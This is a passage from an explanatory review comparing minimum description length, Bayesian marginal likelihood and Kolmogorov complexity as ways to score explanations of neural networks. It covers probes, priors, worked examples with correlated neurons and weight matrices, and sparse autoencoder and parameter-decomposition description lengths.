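Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on MNIST images with random labels. Ordinary training can make a network memorise such labels and reach high training accuracy. The variational code length, however, settled at the length of a code that treats all labels as equally likely, with no information in the weights. With the true labels, the total code length was much shorter, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

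### The prequential code measures the learner

A prequential code length depends on the whole course of training, so a slow start can lengthen it. One large network in Blier and Ollivier's tests predicted CIFAR-10 labels better than chance after about 1,000 images, but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) reports much shorter code lengths for the same labels, achieved mainly by improving how the networks learn as examples arrive. Part of the earlier length had therefore come from the training method.

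This sensitivity to early learning can be useful. Bornschein and colleagues built images from three overlaid digits, one red, one green and one blue, where only the red digit determined the label. After training on 100,000 examples, networks that saw one, two or all three colours did about equally well on new images. But the prequential code was about 430 bits shorter for the network that saw only red, because the others used their first few thousand examples to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits.

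Blier and Ollivier also propose estimating how much information the weights contain by subtracting the length of the labels under the final network from their prequential code length. The difference is the extra length that comes from not having the weights from the start. The message encodes only labels, so it is not obvious that this difference measures the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that on average it is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code matched to the weights that this training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires a network that fits its training labels well but doesn't memorise them so completely that the weights reveal them. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network.

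Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the remainder had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, compared with 0.25 for an existing estimate of the information in the weights. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since a prequential code already tests a network on labels it has not yet trained on.

### Scoring a probe by its code length

In the experiments so far, the network is the explanation and the labels are the data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the same codes to study what a network's activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Probes are usually scored by accuracy, but a probe can be accurate because it has memorised the answers. Voita and Titov instead measured how many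 bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe itself.

Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task that gave every distinct word a randomly chosen tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). But the variational code took 267,000 bits for the control labels and 163,000 for the real ones, and the prequential code took 302,000 and 173,000 respectively. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the code was always shorter for the real task. A short code shows that a probe can easily learn the property from the activations, but not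 that the network uses it.

The two codes mostly agreed in these experiments, unlike in Blier and Ollivier's. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier variational method caused the disagreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two codes as the standard methods for neural networks.

Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a copy whose weights above the lowest layer were random. The trained model's activations almost always gave shorter codes. One exception was the top layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model (54,300 bits against 56,800), but the prequential code was much shorter for the trained one (55,000 bits against 65,000). Which model's activations count as more informative about coreference therefore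 depends on the code used.

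## What does Bayesian likelihood add?

A code length of L bits implies a probability of 2^(−L), so every code length is also a statement about probability. Bayesian statistics starts from the probabilities. Let E be an explanation of a network and let D be the data, a record of the network's activations or outputs on a set of inputs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the explanation once we have seen the data:

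P(E|D) = P(D|E) × P(E) / P(D)

P(D|E) is the likelihood, the probability that the explanation E assigns to the data D. P(E) is the prior, the explanation's probability before we see the data, and P(E|D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(D) is the average likelihood over all the explanations under consideration, weighted by their priors, so it is the same for every explanation we score.

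MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, applied Bayesian methods to neural networks, with the network as the hypothesis and its training examples as the data. To score an explanation of a network, we treat the explanation as the hypothesis and take the data from the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) writes Bayes' rule in this form, where the data are recordings of the network's activations and outputs, including recordings made after a researcher changes a number inside the network.

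The probabilities express what the explanation leaves uncertain. The network need not be random, since the input usually fixes every activation. A verbal explanation, such as "this neuron is active on French text" (a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes), has no likelihood until somebody turns it into specific probabilities for the neuron's values.

### From probabilities to bits

Taking −log2 of both sides of Bayes' rule gives

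−log2 P(E|D) = −log2 P(D|E) − log2 P(E) + log2 P(D)

Taking negative base-2 logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into the code length of the data for a receiver who knows the explanation, and the prior into the code length of the explanation. The remaining term, log₂ P(D), is the same for every explanation, so the most probable explanation is the one with the shortest two-part code, L(E) + L(D|E). Vitányi and Li derive MDL from Bayes' rule in this way in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Conversely, any code for explanations defines a prior, 2^(−L(E)). MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, concludes that each method can always be interpreted as the other, and sees no advantage in MDL over working with the probabilities directly.

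For the network that answers with one of four words, the explanation with the right frequencies needs 1.75 bits per answer on average, and the explanation that treats all four words as equally likely needs 2. Suppose their priors are 2^(−20) and 2^(−1), which add 20 bits and 1 bit to their totals. After ten typical answers the totals are 37.5 and 21 bits, so the cruder explanation is about 90,000 times more probable. The two are equally probable after 76 answers. After a thousand, the totals are 1,770 and 2,001 bits, and the accurate explanation is more probable by a factor of 2^231.

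The two-part code keeps only the explanation with the shortest total description, whereas the posterior gives a probability to every explanation. Vitányi and Li illustrate why this can matter with a coin that lands heads either one time in three or two times in three. If the first hypothesis has a probability of 2/3, using that hypothesis alone predicts heads with a probability of 1/3. The best prediction averages over both hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and is 4/9.

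### Why likelihood alone favours detail

Without the prior, the best explanation would be the one that makes the data most probable. But a model with extra parameters usually contains the simpler model as a special case, so its best fit can't be worse. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, remarks that maximum likelihood "invariably leads to choosing the highest possible dimension", meaning the most parameters.

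An explanation that lists every recorded activation gives those activations a probability of 1, and so a code length of zero. A full copy of the network does the same, including for new inputs.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately come close to this extreme in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic examples by removing noise, on one billion language-model activations, without assuming any particular structure in the activations. The error fell smoothly as they used more computing power. A score based only on fit would therefore keep favoring the model trained with the most computing power, which is itself a neural network that somebody would have to explain. Luo and colleagues use these models for other purposes, such as keeping a language model's text fluent when a researcher alters its activations.

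### Averaging over the parameters

Many explanations leave some numbers open. "These two neurons are correlated" does not state how strongly. To score such an explanation as a whole, we average its likelihood over all the values w that its parameters could take, weighted by the prior. This average is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence:

P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|M, w) P(w|M) dw

MacKay uses the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 to show how marginal likelihood favors simpler families of rules. The rule "add 4 each time" fits exactly, and so does a cubic formula with the coefficients −1/11, 9/11 and 23/11, so both have a best-fit likelihood of 1. The family "add some whole number" has only two numbers to set, the step and the starting value. If each is equally likely to be any whole number from −50 to 50, one of the 101 × 101 combinations produces the sequence, which gives a marginal likelihood of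 about 1 in 10,000. The cubic family has three fractions to set as well as the starting value, and its marginal likelihood is about 2.5 × 10^(−12). Even with equal prior probabilities, the simpler family is favored by forty million to one, or about 25 bits.

The marginal likelihood equals the best-fit likelihood multiplied by the Occam factor, which is at most 1. For a single parameter with a flat prior, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the range that still fits the data divided by the width of the range the prior allowed. If the prior allowed values between 0 and 100 and the data narrow this to an interval of width 1, the factor is 1/100, a penalty of 6.6 bits. MacKay notes that in a two-part code the best precision for stating a parameter is close to its remaining uncertainty, and that the parameter's message length is then almost exactly −log2 of the Occam factor.

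The marginal likelihood is also the product of the probabilities the model gives each data point after learning from the points before it. Taking −log2 of this product gives the prequential code length. For instance, the rule that coded a hundred 1s in 6.7 bits comes from averaging over every possible probability p of a 1, with all values of p equally likely beforehand. The average of p^100 over p from 0 to 1 is 1/101, and −log2 of that is 6.7.

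The marginal likelihood is therefore just as sensitive to poor early predictions. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, stress that it measures how probable the observed data were under the prior, not how well the model will predict new data. As a partial remedy, they score only the later data points, given the earlier ones. Someone who wants to know how an explanation will perform on new inputs has reason to prefer that score.

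### A price per parameter

The integral is usually too hard to compute, but Schwarz found a simple approximation for large samples, now called the Bayesian information criterion or BIC. It charges the same (1/2) log2 n bits per parameter as the standard rule for two-part codes, because each parameter contributes a factor of about 1/√n to the Occam factor. With d parameters, n data points and best-fitting values ŵ,

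−log2 P(D|M) ≈ −log2 P(D|M, ŵ) + (d/2) log2 n

Schwarz's proof assumes independent observations from a single source, and models from a broad class that includes bell curves and coin tosses. The prior must give some weight to every parameter value a model allows. The approximation drops a remainder that stays bounded as n grows, so it is reliable only when n is large and d is fixed. The argument fails for neural networks because many different weight settings can fit equally well, so uncertainty about the weights doesn't shrink in proportion to 1/√n in every direction.

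*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) compares BIC with the older Akaike criterion, whose penalty is about 1.4 bits per parameter for any sample size. Both criteria penalize every parameter equally, while the full Bayesian calculation can treat each one differently.

### Two correlated neurons

Suppose a researcher records two neurons on 1,000 independent inputs. Each neuron's values follow a bell curve with a known centre and spread, and the correlation between them is 0.9. One explanation treats the neurons as unrelated, while another includes the correlation and its strength.

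At a correlation of ρ, knowing one neuron's value leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the other's variance, which here is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The spread is the square root of the variance, and halving the spread of a bell curve saves one bit. The saving per input is therefore

−(1/2) log2(1 − ρ²) = −(1/2) log2 0.19 ≈ 1.2 bits

Over 1,000 inputs the rival explanation saves about 1,200 bits, while the BIC penalty for its one parameter is (1/2) log2 1,000, or about 5 bits, so the correlation is clearly worth stating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of gain co-explanation, the part of the log-likelihood that comes from explaining observations together instead of one at a time. Here co-explanation accounts for the whole gain, because each neuron's own bell curve is the same under both explanations.

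The penalty depends on the prior. If every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, the range that still fits the data is about 0.011 wide, out of a total width of 2, so the penalty is 7.5 bits instead of 5. The difference is negligible beside a saving of 1,200 bits, but it could determine whether a weak correlation saves more than the penalty. At 1,000 inputs, a correlation has to reach about 0.08 to save even 5 bits.

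Activations are continuous numbers, so a probability model gives them densities instead of probabilities. To send a value in finitely many bits, the sender must round it to some precision δ, and its code length is then −log2(density × δ). Each choice of δ gives a different total for the same activations. These are the totals for the two neurons when both have a spread of 1:

| Precision | Unrelated neurons (bits) | Correlated neurons (bits) | Saving (bits) |
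|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 24,000 | 22,800 | 1,200 |
| 0.000001 | 44,000 | 42,800 | 1,200 |

Only the saving in bits doesn't depend on the rounding. The percentage saved does, so a claim that the correlation explains "5% of the bits" would be true in the upper row and false in the lower one. Even the saving is stable only if the rounding is much finer than the spread that remains under each explanation. If one neuron were an exact copy of the other, the formula would give an infinite saving, but the real saving would be the number of bits it takes to record one neuron.

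### Choosing and defending the prior

The 5 bits encode the strength of the correlation but not the choice of these two neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, so specifying one takes about 19 bits. A researcher who found this pair by searching all the pairs for the strongest correlation has to count those 19 bits, but one who had a reason to examine it before seeing the data can fairly leave them out. Among 1,000 unrelated neurons, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.15 by chance. Using it would save about 16 bits, which is more than the 5 bits for the parameter but less than the 24 bits for the parameter and the choice of pair.

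The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to this kind of mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper ran a similar uncorrected analysis on the language model BERT with random weights, and found activations that correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. The prior builds a correction for the number of tests into the score, provided the prior covers every explanation the researcher would have been willing to report.

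The freedom to choose a prior is also a weakness. Llorente and colleagues show that, for a given model and data set, the marginal likelihood can take any value between the lowest and the highest likelihood, depending on the prior over the parameters. A researcher who puts the whole prior on a correlation of 0.9 after seeing the data incurs no penalty, but has only hidden the 7.5 bits in the choice of prior. Gauderis and colleagues separate the description length of an explanation into an objective part, for its structure, and a subjective part, for the effort of interpreting its components. Readers are likely to disagree about the subjective part. MacKay accepts that the numbers depend on such assumptions, but replies that inference without assumptions is impossible. He adds that the details of the assumptions usually matter less as the data grow.

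If two explanations give every observation the same probability, more data of the same kind will leave their posterior odds equal to their prior odds. A preference for simplicity may not separate them either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case where a symmetry of the model swaps two equally small explanations. The posterior stays divided between them, which correctly reflects the uncertainty, whereas a search for the shortest code would return one of them arbitrarily. To separate such explanations, a researcher needs data on which their predictions differ, for instance from changing an activation and recording the effect.

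Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, call the prior the main source of uncertainty in predictions from very limited data. They propose deriving the prior from description length, so that a model whose assumptions take more symbols to write down starts with a lower probability. This extends Solomonoff's universal prior, which is based on program lengths, and like program length, the resulting prior depends on the choice of language.

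## When does Kolmogorov complexity agree with the other two measures?

Solomonoff gave every string a prior probability, now called the universal prior, that depends on the programs that print it. This prior connects program lengths with code lengths and Bayes' rule, and it helps show when the three measures must give nearly the same number of bits.

### A probability for every string

Suppose a universal computer reads its program one bit at a time, and each bit comes from a coin toss. A particular program of L bits then comes up with probability 2^(−L). Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* defines the universal prior of a string x as the probability that the computer prints x and stops:

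m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that print x

The programs must form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1. The total is less than 1 because some sequences of coin tosses make the computer run forever.

The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. Infinitely many other programs also print x, since anyone can pad a program with useless bits. Adding j useless bits gives 2^j new programs, and the added bits make each one 2^j times less probable than the original, so these two factors cancel. Each padded program must also encode j so that the computer skips the right number of bits. This takes about 2 log2 j bits and divides the programs' combined contribution by j². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so padding changes −log2 m(x) by less than two bits.

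Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that all the programs that print x, padded or not, make only a limited difference:

K(x) = −log2 m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x

The proof of the coding theorem turns m into a code. A computer can run all programs side by side and keep an estimate of m(x) for each string x, which rises whenever another program prints x and stops. Each time the estimate doubles, the computer reserves a new, shorter codeword for x, and the last one is about −log2 m(x) bits long. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so the codewords don't run out. One fixed program can decode them all, and its length is the constant in the theorem.

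The estimator that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues applied to trained weights uses this theorem. It approximates m for small blocks by counting how often each block appears in the output of a very large number of small Turing machines, then converts that frequency into bits.

### The universal prior in Bayes' rule

Giving each explanation E the prior m(E) adds K(E) bits to its total, up to a constant. The most probable explanation is then the one with the smallest K(E) − log2 P(D|E), which is the length of a two-part code whose model part is as short as possible. Vitányi and Li prove that, with this prior, the simplest of the most probable explanations is the model that Kolmogorov's split between pattern and noise selects. Their proof assumes that every possible data set has a probability of 1 under at least one of the explanations considered.

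The million-digit string with a 0 in every odd position shows why the proof must specify the simplest model. The model that states the rule and the model that contains only this string both have a total of about 500,000 bits, so they are about equally probable under the universal prior. Choosing the rule requires a separate preference for the smaller model part.

Vitányi and Li show that measuring the data part with Kolmogorov complexity can go wrong. This means replacing −log2 P(D|E) with K(D|E), the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given the explanation. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, and the hypotheses are that it is fair and that it is biased. Bayes' rule favors the biased coin by about 1,000 bits. Under K(D|E), the two hypotheses tie, because a program can print a thousand heads in about 17 bits plus a constant without using either one.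 An explanation of a network scored this way would get credit for regularities it doesn't describe. The likelihood avoids this problem because it depends only on the probabilities that the explanation assigns.

### An upper limit from every model

Let P be any probability distribution that a program can compute, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. For every string x,

K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + K(P) + c

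where c is a constant. The inequality holds because a program can contain the program for P, work out the code that P implies, and decode the codeword for x. The right-hand side is the total length of a two-part code.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that the two sides are close on average when P is simple. If x comes from P, and H(P) is the entropy of P, then

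0 ≤ (average of K(x)) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + c

The left half holds because the shortest programs form a prefix code, and no prefix code has an average length below the entropy. The right half follows from averaging the upper limit on K(x). For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten have an average K close to their entropy, because stating the probability and the number of tosses takes only a few dozen bits plus a constant.

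K and entropy can differ greatly if P is complicated. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a distribution that assigns probability 1 to a single complex string. If the string consists of a million random bits, the entropy is zero and K is about a million. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because anyone who has P can recover the string, so K(P) is also about a million.

Individual strings can also differ from the average, but K(x) is rarely far below −log2 P(x) when x is drawn from P. If it is lower by k bits or more, then P(x) ≤ 2^(−k) × 2^(−K(x)). The values of 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1 over all strings, so the strings with such a gap have a combined probability of at most 2^(−k). For a gap of 20 bits or more, that probability is less than one in a million.

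Vitányi and Li call x typical of P when its code length under P is not much greater than its Kolmogorov complexity. A thousand heads are not typical of a fair coin, because the coin's code uses 1,000 bits for them and a much shorter program can print them. The same comparison can test an explanation. If an explanation assigns the recorded activations a code length of 50,000 bits and somebody finds a 30,000-bit program that prints them, the activations almost certainly did not come from the distribution the explanation describes.

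### Three matrices of the same size

Suppose a network stores a 64 by 64 matrix of weights at 8 bits each, so the uncompressed length is 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits. The table gives typical description lengths for three such matrices. In the random matrix, the weights are independent, and each of the 256 possible values is equally likely. In the shifted matrix, the first row is random, and each later row copies the row above it, moved one place to the right, with the last weight wrapping round to the front. In the generated matrix, the weights come from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed.

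| Code | Random matrix | Shifted matrix | Generated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Learned frequencies | about 33,140 | about 24,800 | about 33,140 |
| Shift rule | infinite | 512 | infinite |
| Shortest program | about 32,768 | 512 plus a short program | at most 128 plus the generator's program |

The code with learned frequencies extends the prequential rule from binary digits to 256 values. It gives each value the probability (times seen so far + 1) / (weights seen so far + 256). The figures for the shift rule exclude the bits needed to state the rule.

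By all three measures, the random matrix has no structure that would shorten its description. Its entropy is 32,768 bits, and fewer than one such matrix in a million has a K more than 20 bits below that. The code with learned frequencies adds about 370 bits because it adapts to chance variation. In Bayesian terms, the evidence favors the simple explanation, that all values are equally likely, over the more flexible one by the same 370 or so bits.

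The three measures also agree on the shifted matrix, provided somebody has thought of the shift rule. A program can contain the first row, which takes 512 bits, and fill in the others with a loop. The matrix has a probability of 2^(−512) under the shift rule, since only the first row is uncertain, and 2^(−32,768) if all the weights are treated as independent. If the shift rule has a prior of only 2^(−20), because the researcher would have considered about a million other rules, the odds in its favor are still 2^32,236 to 1. Three matching weights in the second row provide 24 bits of evidence, which is already enough to make the rule more probable than not. With the universal prior, the penalty might be a few hundred bits instead of 20, which would change the exponent in the odds by about one percent.

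Counting how often each value occurs would not reveal the rule. The code with learned frequencies saves about 8,000 bits because the matrix contains at most 64 different values. But shuffling all 4,096 weights would leave the code's length unchanged, so the saving doesn't depend on the shifts. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues object to measuring a network's complexity by the entropy of its weights because different arrangements of the same values have the same entropy.

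Trained weights seldom follow a rule exactly. If one weight in a later row of the shifted matrix breaks the rule, a program needs about 20 more bits to correct it, 12 for the position and 8 for the value. Under the strict shift rule, the matrix then has probability zero. A researcher can avoid this by allowing each copied weight a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exception, with any value equally likely. The Shannon description length then rises by about 24 bits, close to the program's 20.

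### Where the measures part

Suppose the generator behind the third matrix uses AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. It takes the seed as the key, encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and strings the results together. Each encryption yields 128 bits, so 256 of them fill the matrix. K is at most 128 bits plus the length of a program for the cipher, which might be a few thousand bits but doesn't grow with the matrix.

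If the cipher is secure, no feasible statistical model will save more than a few bits on this matrix. Suppose some model saved at least 20 bits on one generated matrix in a hundred. It could save that much on fewer than one truly random matrix in a million, by the same counting argument that limits the gap between K(x) and −log2 P(x). Anyone could therefore use the model to distinguish the cipher's output from random bits, which cryptographers would count as an attack.

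The difference comes from the computation required, not from using probabilities. A Bayesian could include the explanation "this generator, with an unknown seed" and give it a prior of 2^(−20). Every seed is equally likely, and almost certainly only one produces the matrix, so the total is 20 + 128 = 148 bits. The distribution is computable, but calculating the matrix's probability requires trying 2^128 seeds unless somebody finds a shortcut. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about ten trillion years. Given the right seed, anyone could check the explanation almost instantly.

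Limiting how long programs can run, as Finzi and colleagues do in their measure of structure, would not remove the disagreement. The program that prints the generated matrix runs quickly enough to meet any reasonable limit, but finding that program takes a long time.

Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, and confidence in it comes from the many attempts to find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128, with seven of the usual ten rounds, between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because the attacker must get 2^105 inputs of their choice encrypted, whereas the matrix contains the results of only 256 encryptions. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their researchers had found weaknesses in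 some of the other cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses "have always existed". Finding a weakness can shorten the best code anyone can write for a cipher's output, but it doesn't change the K of that output.

### Which differences matter for networks?

Entropy is defined for a probability distribution, while K is defined for a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Kolmogorov's view that the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams but not a novel. A trained network's weights are like the novel, since there is usually only one set of them and no agreed distribution they came from. Its activations are like the telegrams, because a researcher can run the network on as many inputs as needed and treat the results as draws from a distribution. Entropy and likelihood therefore suit activations and outputs better than they suit weights.

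But a copy of the network reproduces every activation from the inputs, so the K of the activations given the inputs never exceeds the K of the weights by more than a constant. A statistical explanation leaves some uncertainty about every input, so its total length grows without limit and, with enough data, exceeds the length of a complete copy of the network. In the example of two correlated neurons, the better explanation needed about 22.8 bits per input at a precision of 0.001. If the neurons belonged to the 67-million-weight language model, an uncompressed copy of the network, at about 2.1 billion bits, would be shorter after about 94 million inputs.

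K also uses a fixed universal language, whereas a researcher chooses a class of models. Duersch and Catanach treat choosing a class of models as a special case of using a universal language, because choosing a network design and a prior over its parameters restricts a much broader prior over all possible descriptions. The broader prior still depends on the language, or interpreter, that turns descriptions into probability distributions. Given several interpreters, they weight each one by how many symbols the others need to simulate it, but this leaves open which interpreters to include.

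The narrower class of statistical models can be the better choice for a network. Training may leave some starting weights unchanged if they hardly affect the output. These weights have low Kolmogorov complexity because a pseudorandom generator produced them, but a statistical model treats them as noise, which is more useful to someone who wants to know what the network has learned. Kolmogorov complexity is more useful for a network that has learned to encrypt its inputs with AES. Statistical tests of its outputs would find no structure, but "it encrypts the input with this key" would be a short and complete account of its behaviour. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the hidden rule is part of what the network does or only part of how its weights were generated.

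K's uncomputability matters little when a researcher compares two explanations, because their two-part totals are enough to rank them. It matters when a researcher claims that an explanation captures all the structure in a network, because Chaitin's limit prevents anyone from proving that a description longer than a few thousand bits is the shortest possible. For example, the random matrix and the generated one get the same score from every code that anyone can feasibly run, although the generated one has a description many times shorter.

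## Which part of a network should be described?

Researchers have to choose which part of a network to measure as well as how to measure it. Some have looked for short descriptions of a network's activations and others for short descriptions of its weights, although many ultimately want a short description of its computation.

### Sending activations through a sparse autoencoder

The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, computes 768 numbers, called activations, in each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, approximates these activations using a large dictionary of features. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of 768 numbers. An encoder gives every feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. A decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results. Training brings this sum close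 to the original activations while keeping the number of active features, L0, small.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey treat an SAE as a lossy two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. The receiver runs the decoder and recovers the activations to within an agreed error. With D features in the dictionary, it takes log2 D bits to name an active feature and B bits to state its strength, so

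bits per token ≈ L0 × (B + log2 D)

The table compares a real SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes, at 7 bits per number.

| What the sender transmits | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | – | – | 5,376 |
| One feature for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257^128 | about 2,006 |

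The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds the 7 bits for the strength to the 1,999 bits for the name, giving 2,006. The comparison is also slightly unfair, as the paper acknowledges, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing.

The corrected figure is not much worse than the SAE's, so the main objection to the giant dictionary is the length of its decoder. A decoder for 25,000 features contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits. The codes for about 96,000 tokens take up the same space, so the decoder's length becomes negligible with enough data. A dictionary with one entry for each possible text has far more entries than any data set has tokens, so its decoder never becomes negligible.

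Researchers usually judge SAEs by reconstruction error and L0. By that standard a wider dictionary is nearly always better, because more specialised features allow fewer to be active at once. In the extreme case, every activation has its own feature, L0 is 1, and the dictionary is a list of the data. Description length penalises width because naming a feature from a larger dictionary takes more bits. Doubling a dictionary of 25,000 features, with 65 active per token, adds one bit to each name, or 65 bits per token, so it shortens the description only if it removes at least three of the 65 active features.

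Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tested this on the MNIST digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to reach the same mean squared error, 0.0150. They then rounded each strength to about 5 bits, which changed the error by about 0.0001, and computed the entropy of the rounded strengths. In narrow SAEs with many active features, the features looked like small fragments of digits, and stating their strengths took most of the bits. In wide SAEs with few active features, the features looked like whole digits from the data set, and naming them took more bits. The shortest description lay in between, with features that looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. The result is encouraging, but they judged the features by eye, and the data were images rather than a network's activations.

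### When should a feature split?

SAEs with larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one feature for each concept, or three features for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The three-feature version always has a lower L0, because a token with both concepts activates one feature instead of two.

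Either version can take fewer bits, depending on how often A and B occur together. If they occur independently, stating which features are active takes 0.938 bits per token with two features and 0.954 with three. If nine in ten tokens with A also have B, the three-feature version takes 0.598 bits, so the extra feature is worth having.

A shorter description can also have a higher L0, the average number of active features per token. Suppose half of all tokens concern animals, and half of those concern birds. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per token. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 1.5 bits, although L0 rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

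### Independent additivity

If compression were the only criterion, any decoder that shortened the message would qualify, even one where the meaning of each feature depended on all the others. *Interpretability as Compression* therefore adds a requirement called independent additivity, under which the explanation of a set of active features must be roughly the sum of their individual explanations. Without it, someone studying a dictionary of 25,000 features might have to examine 312 million pairs, as well as larger groups.

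A decoder that adds up directions meets this requirement. So does a tree of features like the one for animals and birds, because a person can understand each tree separately. A general nonlinear decoder doesn't. The requirement can lengthen the message, because a sender who codes each feature or tree separately can't exploit correlations between them. So even in this framework, the preferred explanation is the shortest of the readable ones.

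### What later work did with SAE description length

Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit description length with limiting unwanted feature splitting, guiding the choice of dictionary size and making the explanation unique. They leave open how to ensure that the features affect what the network does. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) mentions the method as a way to choose both dictionary size and L0, and shows that when L0 is too low, even small correlations between concepts lead an SAE to mix them in one feature.

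Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used description length to examine whether a feature should be a single direction. The orientation of a curve, for example, varies around a circle, and an ordinary SAE cuts that circle into slices with a separate feature for each. They instead grouped directions into blocks, so that one block can represent the whole circle. They trained these models on DINOv3, a vision model. Wider dictionaries, more active blocks and larger blocks all lowered the reconstruction error, so error alone couldn't show which design was best.

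The description length per token of a block dictionary can be computed by adding the bits needed to name the active blocks, give the coordinates inside each block, and encode the remaining error, plus the dictionary's own bits divided by the number of tokens. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits on naming. Naming one block of four directions out of 8,192 blocks takes 13 bits, while naming any four of the same 32,768 directions takes about 55. Larger blocks also leave less error to encode, but they need more coordinates.

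Fel and colleagues chose how much error to allow by degrading the activations until performance began to drop on tasks that rely on them. Image classification was almost unaffected until a fifth of the variance was lost. At that level of error, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and they beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Blocks that could have up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average, which also supports choosing small blocks.

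A short code need not have one feature per concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies artificial activations made by adding known, perpendicular concept directions. If every feature stands for exactly one concept, each active feature removes one unit of error, so one unit remains when three concepts are present and only two features can be active. But a feature that combines two concepts removes two units when both are present, so a small SAE has less error if it merges concepts that often occur together. In one simulation, the features of a three-feature SAE started close to single concepts and became mixtures during training.

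Mencattini and colleagues count active features instead of bits and leave out the decoder, so their result is more directly about sparsity than description length. The calculation for concepts A and B supports a similar conclusion, however, because when the two concepts often occurred together, a combined feature saved more bits than it took to describe.

### Splitting the weights into components

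An SAE describes the results of a computation but not how the network turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing the weights instead. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may lie in several layers, but Braun and colleagues expect a single vector, with one entry for each weight in the network, to capture their contribution. Subtracting that vector from the weights should not change the network's output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant.

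Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for a set of such lists, called components. The components must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each component should also be simple, which the method measures by rank. A matrix of rank one is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A 768-by-768 matrix of rank one can be described with 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

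Braun and colleagues aim to minimise what they call mechanistic description length. With C components in total, the length for one input is

Σ (log2 C + α × rank), over the components in use

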